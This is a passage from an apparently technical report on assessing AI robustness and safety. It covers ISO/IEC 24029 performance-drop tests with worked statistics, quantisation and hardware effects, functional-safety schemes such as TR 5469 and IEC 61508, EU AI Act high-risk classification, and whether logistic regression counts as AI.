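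The choice of measure affects this comparison too. Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. An Austrian might say "Der Termin ist im Jänner" ("The appointment is in January"), and the recogniser might write "Januar", the usual word in Germany. One word in five is wrong, a rate of 20%, though most readers would understand the transcript. If the caller says "Der Termin ist nicht im Jänner" and the recogniser omits "nicht" ("not"), the rate is lower, at one word in six or about 17%, but the transcript has the opposite meaning.

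A system can also face a different mix of familiar inputs. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser whose intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but whose users are 80% male. If it recognises 96% of men's words and 90% of women's, its overall accuracy is 93% with equal numbers, 94.8% when 80% of speakers are men and 91.2% when 80% are women, with no change to the model or to how anyone speaks.

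The ISO/IEC draft presents this example under out-of-domain robustness, which includes robustness to data with a different distribution. But it also discusses robustness to distribution shift in the subclause on in-domain assessment. An organisation has to document which of the two kinds it assesses, so two organisations could run the same test and label it differently. The draft is clearer about adversarial examples, treating resistance to them as part of in-domain robustness.

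ISO/IEC accept that robustness can come from organisational measures. For example, the recogniser's operator could detect Austrian German and transfer those calls to a person. The evaluator would then test the detector as well as the transcripts. If the detector catches 900 of 1,000 Austrian calls, the other 100 go to a recogniser that wasn't designed for them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of 10,000 calls from Germany, staff must answer another 200 calls. A company that reports only the 900 successful transfers leaves out the 100 missed calls and the 200 unnecessary transfers.

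### The performance-drop test

Suppose an evaluator applies the performance-drop test from Part 3 to an image classifier. The classifier is 95.0% accurate on 2,000 clean images and 91.5% accurate on a separate set of 2,000 perturbed images. The organisation allows a drop of 4 percentage points, and the measured drop is 3.5, so the classifier passes.

ISO/IEC does not specify the 4-point limit or name an outside body to set it. The organisation has to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use case, context, existing knowledge and good practice, and justify it in its documentation. It should normally do this when it first plans the system. If it doesn't, it has to set the threshold during development, taking a baseline evaluation into account. This lets a developer who finds a drop of 3.5 points in the baseline evaluation choose 4 as the limit. A customer can avoid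 this by writing its own limit into the contract before development begins.

A standard that limits how far performance may drop also needs to set a minimum level of performance. Otherwise, a classifier that falls from 60% to 58% could pass while one that falls from 99% to 94% fails, even though the second is far better in both conditions.

Sampling error is another problem. The two sets are samples, and other images would have given slightly different results. For independent images, the standard error of the drop is

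√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000 + 0.915 × 0.085 / 2,000) ≈ 0.79 percentage points

The 95% interval is 3.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 to 5.1 points, so the data are consistent with a true drop well above the limit. If the true drop were 4.5 points, the classifier would still have roughly a one in four chance of passing.

Under the draft's rule, a system counts as robust if the *measured* drop is below the threshold. The clause on this test doesn't require an interval, so the classifier passes despite the uncertainty. A stricter organisation could require the upper end of the interval to be below 4. This classifier would then fail until someone collected better evidence.

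### Testing the same images in both conditions

The evaluator can often get a narrower interval without collecting more images by testing each image before and after the perturbation. Some images are difficult in any condition. If each condition uses a separate set, one set may contain more of these images by chance, which adds noise to the comparison. Using the same images in both conditions largely removes this noise.

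| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 1,820 | 80 | 1,900 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 1,830 | 170 | 2,000 |

Only the 90 images on which the classifier was right in one condition and wrong in the other contribute to the drop. With b for the 80 images that became wrong, c for the 10 that became right and n for the 2,000 images, the standard error is

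√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 0.47 percentage points

The interval now runs from about 2.6 to 4.4 points. It is about 40% narrower but still includes 4, so the paired test is also inconclusive. If the proportions stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 6,700 image pairs to bring the upper end below 4. With separate sets, the evaluator would need more than 19,000 images in each.

Pairing helps only if the classifier tends to make mistakes on the same images in both conditions. If the errors were unrelated, about 253 images would change between right and wrong, and the interval would be as wide as before. The images also have to be independent. Ten noisy versions of each of 200 photographs provide less information than 2,000 different photographs.

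Part 3 allows both paired data and separate sets. ISO/IEC recommend that paired data consist of minimal pairs, in which the two versions differ only in the condition under test. They associate these pairs with targeted tests and separate sets with performance drops, but they don't forbid using pairs to measure a drop. Separate sets may be unavoidable when a condition can't be changed between recordings, such as whether a speaker is Austrian or German. The condition under test must then be the main difference between the sets. If all the foggy images came from motorways and all the clear ones from towns, the result would mix the effect of fog with the effect of location.

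TS 4213 includes the McNemar test, which compares the two kinds of change in paired results. In its basic form, the test statistic is (80 − 10)² divided by 80 + 10, or about 54. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the perturbation almost certainly affects accuracy. The evaluator still needs the interval to find out whether the drop is below 4 points, because the McNemar test only checks whether there is any drop.

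### Changes of precision and hardware

Developers usually train a network on powerful processors, but it may run on a phone, a camera or an aircraft computer. To make it fit, they often quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. A network with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 100 megabytes at 8 bits. Rounding the weights also changes the function the network computes.

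Rounding a network's constants to fit a processor can invalidate a proof, as the earlier two-unit network shows. Its output was y = A − B − 0.1, and the lowest value within a radius of 0.09 was 0.02, so y was positive throughout that radius. If a processor can store the constant only in steps of 1/8, it rounds 0.1 to 0.125 and the lowest output falls to −0.005, so the proof for the original network doesn't hold for the one in the product. With steps of 1/128, the constant becomes about 0.102 and the lowest output is 0.018, so the property still holds. The margin in the original proof determines how much rounding the network can tolerate.

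A network's outputs can change when it runs on a different processor, even if every weight stays the same. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but a network may add thousands of products for each unit, and different processors group these additions differently.

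In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme compared the results of convolutional networks on 75 platforms, keeping the trained model and the input fixed. The results differed between platforms, and sometimes between runs on the same platform. An example on their slides uses two Intel processors and one AMD processor to classify pictures of clothing.

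| Input | Two Intel processors | AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Shirt, 0.98742348 | Shirt, 0.98742346 |
| Near tie | Shirt, 0.50000011 | Coat, 0.49999996 |

The tiny difference in confidence has no practical effect in the clear case, but an equally small one changes the label in the near tie. Near ties may be rare in ordinary data, so a change of processor will often leave overall accuracy almost the same. Stability tests and adversarial tests deliberately look for inputs close to a boundary between classes, so their results are more likely to change. Schlögl and colleagues tested convolutional networks, so their results don't show how large the effect is for transformers.

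Quantisation usually introduces much larger errors than a change in the order of additions. For values close to 1, rounding to steps of 1/128 can cause an error about 65,000 times as large as standard 32-bit rounding does. If developers quantise a model, such as the image classifier from the previous example, an evaluator should therefore repeat the robustness tests as well as the accuracy test.

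| | Original | Quantised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on perturbed images | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Drop | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

The quantised classifier now exceeds the allowed drop of 4 points, but a check on clean images alone would show a loss of only half a point, which many teams would accept. The half-point figure can also hide larger changes. On the 2,000 clean images, the quantised version might get 40 wrong that the original got right, and 30 right that the original got wrong. The number of correct results would fall by only 10 even though 70 images had changed.

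Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 refers to the deployment subclause of Part 2 for details of changes in arithmetic and in the order of calculations. It recommends statistical tests of whether a change of arithmetic or technology causes the network to violate the thresholds from its original validation. An organisation that carries out this assessment must consider, where applicable, the new arithmetic of each operator and any reordering of calculations. Because the assessment is only recommended ("should"), although its content is required ("shall"), an organisation might skip it and still claim conformity if it can justify doing so.

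Architecture affects this work, although the ISO/IEC clause doesn't name any architectures. An operator is a single type of calculation, such as a multiplication or a ReLU. A small ReLU network uses only a few operators. A transformer also uses exponentials and divisions in its attention layers, so its evaluator has more to check under the same rule.

The proofs described in Part 2 need the same care because they generally establish properties of a network's ideal arithmetic. Even if a verification tool accounts for its own rounding errors, its proof may not cover how the product's processor rounds or the order in which it adds numbers. Developers can reduce this problem by verifying the quantised network itself, or by requiring a margin larger than a justified bound on the numerical error. They also have to repeat the analysis if a software update changes the order of calculations.

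### Latency, memory and lost connections

ISO/IEC TS 4213 lists latency, throughput, efficiency and energy consumption under computational complexity. Latency is the time a system takes to return one result, and throughput is the number of results it returns in a given time. For example, a processor might classify one image in 20 milliseconds, or a batch of 32 in 160 milliseconds. Batching raises throughput from 50 to 200 images a second but makes the latency for each image eight times as long. The longer latency may be acceptable for classifying an archive of old photographs, but not for a vehicle that has to brake.

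An average can also hide rare delays. If 1% of results take 900 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second covers 9 metres while waiting for one of them. An evaluator can include these delays in the accuracy figure by counting late results as wrong. If the network is 95% accurate and 1% of its results are late, with lateness unrelated to correctness, its accuracy within the time limit is about 94%.

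TS 4213 has no heading for memory or lost connectivity, and the draft of Part 3 sets no requirements specifically for latency, memory or connections. The drafts on language and computer vision each have a clause on resources, but CEN uses the term for what an evaluation needs, such as enough varied test data. ISO/IEC 25010, a general quality model for software, does include response time, resource use and availability, but it sets no limits for a particular product.

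Memory can affect the domain as well as the speed. Suppose the hospital moves its classifier to a tablet with enough memory to process only 500 words at a time, and the software cuts off the rest of each note without warning. A 2,000-word note is still within the documented domain, but the model never receives three-quarters of it. Tests on short notes wouldn't reveal the problem, so the hospital has to test the longest notes on the tablet.

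Lost connections matter if the classifier runs on a supplier's server. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 notes, receives no answer for 20 and gets the right label for 931 of the other 980. The supplier can report 95% accuracy on the notes it processed, but only 93.1% of all the notes received a correct label. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness in Part 3 is broad enough to include conditions other than the input data, so the hospital could treat a lost connection as one of them. It would then have to specify the expected response, such as passing every unanswered note to a clinician within five minutes, and test that response by disconnecting the server.

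## Application and consequences of failure

Several schemes grade AI by its use, because the same error can do more harm in one use than in another. An image detector that misses one person in a thousand may be good enough to count visitors in a shop, where a miss makes the count slightly wrong, but far too unreliable to stop an industrial robot, which could crush a worker the detector missed.

Suppose three companies use the same detector, a convolutional network that marks people in camera images. Its developers fixed the weights before release.

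- A robot manufacturer connects it to the brakes of a mobile warehouse robot, which stops when a person comes near.
- A maker of safety controllers runs it over old warehouse recordings to find scenes with people. Engineers turn these scenes into test cases for a controller that uses laser scanners.
- A shop uses it to count visitors at the entrance.

### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function, such as the robot's stop, puts equipment into a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard arises. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes using AI inside safety functions, using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. India adopted the text unchanged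 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and it presents its classification scheme only as an example. The scheme classifies AI by technology class and by usage level, which describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The examples in the table are invented.

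| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Operates in a safety-relevant system and can make the function's decisions automatically | The detector that stops the robot |
| A2 | Operates in such a system but can't make the function's decisions | A model that looks for signs of wear in the brakes |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that proposes stopping distances for a controller |
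| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A tool for designing a warning display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy aisles |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it | A stock counter in an isolated part of the robot's computer |

The robot's detector is clearly at level A1. The test-case generator is harder to classify. On a literal reading it is at B1, because the controller under test will stop a robot automatically. But the detector only selects scenes for tests and has no part in the controller's design, so its users could argue for B2.

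The shop's counter is normally outside the scheme because there is no safety function for it to affect. It comes under the scheme if the shop uses the count to open and close its automatic doors. The doors have a sensor that stops them from closing on people, and the counter then affects how often that sensor has to act. ISO/IEC give a change in this "demand rate" as an example of level C.

The boundary between C and D can be difficult to apply. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to a system that helps operators refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it becomes flammable. A separate shutdown system with conventional logic closes the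 valves when the gas reaches the flammable limit, whatever the AI predicts. Flehmig and colleagues chose level D because the shutdown system is independent of the AI.

Level C seems to fit better. The forecasts are meant to lower the demand rate by helping operators avoid shutdowns, but a falsely reassuring forecast could raise it. If the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands and faces two demands a year, the expected rate is one failure in 500 years. If bad forecasts delay the operators and double the number of demands, the expected rate rises to one failure in 250 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before.

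### Technology classes

The technology class describes how far safety methods can deal with the AI.

- Class I is for AI that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is for AI that these standards don't fully cover, but for which developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III is for AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

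The next table shows how ISO/IEC combine the two axes.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing safety standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements suited to the usage level | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

The AI may continue to learn in use only at level D. In the hydrogen example, the developers would need additional methods for a Class II model at level C and would have to freeze it. Neither requirement applies at level D.

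ISO/IEC assign classes by looking first at where a model's parameters come from, not at the name of its architecture. If engineers set the parameters of a simple linear function by hand, they can review them like other engineering decisions, so the function is Class I. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards. ISO/IEC say neural networks are often too complex for this, but they don't put every neural network in a higher class. A network of two ReLU units, like the one used to illustrate interval bounds, might qualify for Class I because engineers can check every case by hand.

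A product can contain elements of several classes. In the robot, the software libraries that multiply numbers can be Class I, while the trained detector is Class II or III. A model can also move from Class III to Class II without any change to its weights if researchers develop a safety method for it.

### The three-stage realisation principle

For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, ISO/IEC divide the work into three stages: data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and processing that generates outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break each property into topics, find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria. They must argue that meeting these criteria satisfies a general risk criterion, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

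One of ISO/IEC's worked examples is a warehouse robot similar to the robot in this section. A neural network estimates distances from camera images, and conventional software stops the robot if something is too near. ISO/IEC place the network at level A1 and in Class II. The table shows how three of ISO/IEC's properties apply to the person detector, using invented criteria.

| Stage | Property | Question | Acceptance criterion |
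|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Specifiability: whether developers can state what the system needs | Which postures, clothing and lighting do the images have to include? | The data include every hazardous situation from the risk analysis |
| Knowledge induction | Domain shift: a difference between training and operating conditions | How does the customer's warehouse differ from those in the training data? | Developers add images for every important difference |
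| Processing and output | Verifiability | What counts as finding a person in time? | The robot stops at least 50 centimetres away in every planned test |

Test data also have to reflect the risk analysis. ISO/IEC ask whether the data cover every hazardous situation and its reasonable variations, whether there are enough varied examples of each, and whether the results stay stable under expected changes. Suppose the hazard is a person hidden by a pallet, with three postures, three kinds of lighting, three kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment. These make 81 combinations, but a well-chosen set of nine includes every pair of values at least once. Those nine tests could still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

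ISO/IEC list stricter measures for stricter safety requirements in an annex based mainly on a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. For robustness, the low level includes cross-validation, and the middle level adds adversarial training and smoothing. The high level adds formally checked training and an evaluation of the largest safe perturbation. ISO/IEC describe these known techniques without requiring them. But a customer that made the high level a condition of purchase could exclude many large models, as a rule that accepts only proofs would.

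Developers can also reduce the risk by designing the rest of the system around the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three patterns from the draft of TR 5469. In the robot, a back-up could apply the brakes whenever a check finds the detector's output unreliable. A supervisor could restrict the robot to low speeds, whatever speed the AI requests. If neither is possible, developers can combine several AI components and have them vote.

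Voting works best if the components fail for different reasons. If each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one person in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as a lack of crouching people in both training sets, both miss about one in 10,000. Egawa and Mariani suggest separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and AI technologies. A convolutional network and a transformer could therefore make a useful pair. But a different architecture isn't enough by itself, because adversarial examples often work across architectures, as ISO/IEC warn.

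### From a report to requirements

ISO/IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, registered as a project on 6 May 2024, will contain requirements, which according to DIN concern terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Developers are supposed to use them together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product.

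Part 1 covers nearly the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, but it adds AI that helps verify safety functions. The detector that generates test cases would therefore clearly be within its scope. DIN's abstract doesn't mention usage levels or technology classes, so it is unclear whether Part 1 will make them compulsory or replace them.

Part 2 will give guidance. According to the proposal on the British Standards Institution's website, this part applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, with particular details for machine learning. Experts from SC 42 are writing the series with specialists from IEC's functional safety committee, SC 65A.

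On 11 April 2026, comments closed on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the part that contains examples. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still cited the series, TS 22440, as a committee draft. They describe TR 5469 as an initial guide that gives no recommendations for some problems. Until ISO/IEC publish the new series, a robot manufacturer has to write its own "appropriate" requirements for a Class II detector and persuade an assessor that they are sufficient.

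### IEC 61508 and machinery

IEC 61508 is the basic functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, depending on how much the function has to reduce the risk. *AI at work* (2021) identifies IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 as especially important related standards for machinery.

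The 2010 edition of Part 3, on software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for software architecture. IEC make no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and advise against it at SIL 2 to 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband and Schäbe, treats this table as the standard's main source on AI.

The entry concerns only AI that corrects faults, whereas the robot's detector looks for people. Even for fault correction, a developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it to an assessor. IEC are reviewing the entry for a future edition, alongside SC 42's work. ISO/IEC say that some other functional safety standards do forbid AI, but don't name them in that passage.

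In an annex to TR 5469, ISO/IEC go through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one and consider how they apply to AI.

| Technique for ordinary software | ISO/IEC's view for AI |
|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes and interface tests | Applicable |
| Coding standards | Applicable to general libraries, but very difficult for trained models |
| Tests that execute every line and branch | Possible for the code, but less informative, and coverage of the inputs can be difficult |
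| Limits on module size | A limit on units, connections or layers can replace a limit on lines of code |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, but hardly for a whole AI application |
| Design without stored state | Not appropriate |

The third row matters most for the detector. In ordinary software, different inputs take different branches through the code, and engineers can check whether their tests cover every branch. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so a single photograph may execute every line. The coverage report would then show 100%, although the engineers would know nothing about how the detector treats other photographs.

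The robot's detector also needs a limit on its failure rate. Braband and Schäbe argue that AI trained on data has a probability of failure, which must count towards the rate of dangerous failures allowed for a safety function. Suppose the robot's stop function has to meet SIL 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. If the detector is allowed half of that rate, it may cause at most one dangerous failure in 2 million hours. If two people an hour cross the robot's path, the detector may miss at most one person in 4 million.

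The manufacturer would need about 12 million independent crossings without a miss to support this figure with 95% confidence by testing alone. One robot would take nearly 700 years to record that many. The detector has several chances to spot each person because it gets many images of them, but a pallet that hides someone in one image probably hides them in the next. The manufacturer therefore needs other evidence or another safety design.

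A laser scanner could stop the robot instead, with the detector only slowing it down earlier. The detector then moves from level A1 to level C, because it affects how often the scanner has to act. The manufacturer no longer has to show that the detector can stop the robot at SIL 2. But a scanner near the floor may not detect someone leaning into the robot's path above its beam, and the manufacturer can no longer rely on the detector to cover that hazard.

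For the test-case generator, IEC 61508 already makes a clearer distinction than levels B1 and B2 do. It separates development tools that can introduce an error into the software from tools that can only fail to reveal one. The detector is the second kind. Suppose the recordings contain 200 scenes with crouching people and the detector finds 140. If the controller fails only in circumstances found in the other 60, the tests won't reveal the fault. The engineers have to assess how much they rely on the tool, and they can compensate by adding scenes by hand.

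IEC 61508 demands nothing of the shop's counter as long as no safety function depends on it.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, car manufacturers grade hazards by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The result is an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. These letters are unrelated to the usage levels in TR 5469, where D is the least demanding.

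ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. The contents list of its draft includes subclauses on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems and on safety activities for the whole system. A manufacturer that used a person detector to trigger a car's emergency braking would therefore start from the hazard to pedestrians and derive the detector's requirements from it. If the car used the detector only to count passers-by for a traffic survey, a missed pedestrian would create no such hazard.

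A detector can also be dangerous when no component has broken, for example if it works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such performance limits, and Egawa and Mariani point to its annex on machine learning. In their own automotive example, ISO/IEC place a deep network that interprets camera images at level A1 and in Class II, the same result as for the warehouse robot.

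In aviation, EASA also grades human authority, with six levels in Issue 2 of its concept paper. The table applies them to a version of the detector used to find vehicles on a runway.

| Level | Role of the AI | Authority of the person | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Outlines the vehicle on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full | Recommends breaking off the landing |
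| 2A | Acts as the person directs | Full | Flies the aircraft away after the pilot's decision |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Breaks off the landing while the pilot monitors it |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited | Alerts a remote pilot only if it can't handle the situation |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Lands an aircraft that nobody supervises |

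Issue 2 gives guidance for levels 1 and 2, and leaves level 3 for later. A system's authority is separate from both its development assurance level, which reflects the consequences of a failure, and EASA's limits based on learning paradigm. For example, a display at level 1A can contribute to a crash if pilots trust it in fog, while a fully automatic system for cabin lighting may be harmless.

A person's authority to override an AI system protects people only if that person understands the situation. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going slowly, without realising there is black ice on the road. Here the option to override adds a risk. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the detector and evidence that people intervene at the right time.

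### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, which the provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first is product safety. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is such a product itself, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second route is a list of uses in eight areas:

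- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system on this list can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Neither route into the category depends on architecture, although the system must first meet the Act's definition of AI.

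The robot's detector is a safety component because its failure endangers people. The Act's original 2024 text included machinery in its list of products, so the detector was high-risk if the machinery rules required an outside assessment. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the manufacturer also has to check the current list. High-risk status brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, which the standards requested by the Commission are meant to support.

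The detector that generates test cases is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it isn't part of the controller that customers receive and software testing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. TR 5469, by contrast, covers AI used in development because a mistake there can leave a fault in the finished product. The controller's maker still has to meet the safety rules for the controller itself.

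Counting visitors isn't on the list either. If the shop used the same cameras to evaluate how quickly its staff served customers, the system could become high-risk under the employment heading, even with the same weights. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop owner would then have those duties even if the supplier had sold the detector only for counting visitors.

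These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for product safety. An amending law has postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The table compares what the schemes ask of the three companies.

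| Scheme | Stopping the robot | Generating test cases | Counting visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 (advice only) | Level A1, with additional methods for a Class II detector | Level B1 or B2, with additional methods suited to a development tool | Nothing, unless the count affects a safety function |
| IEC 61508 | Evidence for the SIL of the stop | An assessment of how far engineers rely on the tool | Nothing |
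| ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's concept paper | Nothing, because the robot is neither a road vehicle nor an aircraft | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | All of them, if the detector meets both product-safety conditions | Probably none | None, unless the purpose changes to a listed use |

### Technical differences within a usage level

Two detectors with the same use can need very different evidence. Suppose the robot manufacturer is choosing between a small ReLU network with a proof of stability and a large vision transformer with only test results. Both would be at level A1, need to meet the same SIL, and fall into the same AI Act category. A buyer who knew only these grades would miss a difference that affects how strong the evidence is.

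In TR 5469, the technology class is meant to record such differences, and it works at the extremes. A linear function that engineers can fully review is Class I and can use existing standards, while a model with no sufficient safety methods is Class III and has no accepted route to level A1. The same technical difference has no effect on safety for the shop's counter, so it makes sense that the class does not matter at level D.

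Class II, the middle class, is much less informative than the classes on either side of it. The ReLU network and the transformer could both be Class II, because the class only requires that developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the effectiveness of these methods varies between applications and usage levels, but the label doesn't show whether a team relied on a proof, a statistical certificate or a set of tests.

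The result also depends on which properties the developers choose, and ISO/IEC leave this choice to each case. A team that omitted domain shift would have one fewer property to satisfy and might reach Class II more easily, even if its detector had never been trained or tested on images from the customer's warehouse. In their robot example, ISO/IEC analyze one property at one stage in detail and state that the same analysis covers the others. They set no numerical thresholds.

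Technology class therefore supplies only part of the information that the usage level leaves out. TS 22440-1 could fill the gap by requiring manufacturers to publish the chosen properties and acceptance criteria along with the class and the kind of evidence. The AI Act has no equivalent of the technology class, so this detail has to come from harmonised standards or the provider's documentation.

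## Systems that are not deep neural networks

Many AI systems contain no deep neural network. Banks use logistic regression to score loan applicants, engineers use decision trees to predict ground movement in earthquakes, and some hospitals use rules written by specialists. Assessors can often check these models more thoroughly than they can check a deep network. But some standards and laws leave these models out, and several robustness methods for neural networks don't work on them.

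### The legal definition of an AI system

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of techniques in an annex. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as expert systems), and a third group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Logistic regression, a common statistical method for yes-or-no predictions, belonged in the third group.

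Legislators dropped the list before they adopted the Act in 2024. Article 3(1) instead describes what an AI system does. Such a system works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may also adapt after release. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but not statistical ones. The recital also excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people.

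The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give its reading of this definition. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission counts expert systems as AI if they draw conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded. It places four groups of systems outside the definition:

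- systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods"
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

These boundaries are hard to apply. The Commission lists search among logic- and knowledge-based AI techniques, yet excludes a chess program that works by searching. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's comment on the draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples.

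The exclusion of simple predictions depends on performance as well as structure, because it covers any system that performs no better than a basic statistical rule. A neural network that forecasts a shop's sales no better than the daily average could therefore fall outside the definition, then come within it after better training.

The table compares the Act with the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Entries with "probably" are inferences from the Commission's general description of machine learning, because the guidelines don't mention decision trees or support vector machines.

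| System | ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 to 3 | EU AI Act, under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or group of trees fitted to data | Outside | Probably covered |
| Support vector machine | Outside | Probably covered |
| Linear regression | Outside | Disputed |
| Logistic regression | Covered on a literal reading | Disputed |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Covered | Probably covered |
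| Expert system that draws inferences | Outside | Covered |
| Fixed rules in ordinary code | Outside | Outside |
| Hybrid that includes a neural network | At least the network is covered | Probably covered |

### Logistic regression as a network with one neuron

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

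p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Logistic regression calculates a score, s, from a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability, p, with a sigmoid function. A single artificial neuron with a sigmoid activation function performs the same calculation. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 sets no minimum size for a neural network, so read literally, it covers logistic regression. It does not cover linear regression, which outputs s itself and lacks the non-linear function that the definition requires. This difference matters little for a yes-or-no decision, because a bank that approves loans when p is above 50% makes the same decisions as one that approves them when s is above 0.

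The robustness of such a model is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose a bank uses s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both scaled from 0 to 1. An applicant at (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.5 and a probability of about 62%, so the bank approves the loan. If each input can change by up to r, the score can fall by at most 3r + 2r. The decision therefore can't change while r is below 0.1. The general formula for the radius is

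|s| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Even with thousands of inputs, this takes a computer a fraction of a second, so an assessor can give a proof for every applicant, which is rarely possible for a large transformer.

The model's legal status is much less certain. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the MLex news article *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Commission's sentence can also be read more narrowly, as excluding only systems that speed up or approximate regression. In the same passage, the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computational performance with adjustments to a decision-making model.

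The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* uses that contrast to argue that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who receives public benefits, because such a system adjusts a decision-making model.

The narrower reading fits the rest of the Act better. The Commission describes supervised learning from labelled data as AI, and banks fit logistic regression to labelled data on past loans. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under the wider reading, a bank could avoid the high-risk duties by choosing logistic regression, even though a wrong refusal would harm the applicant just as much.

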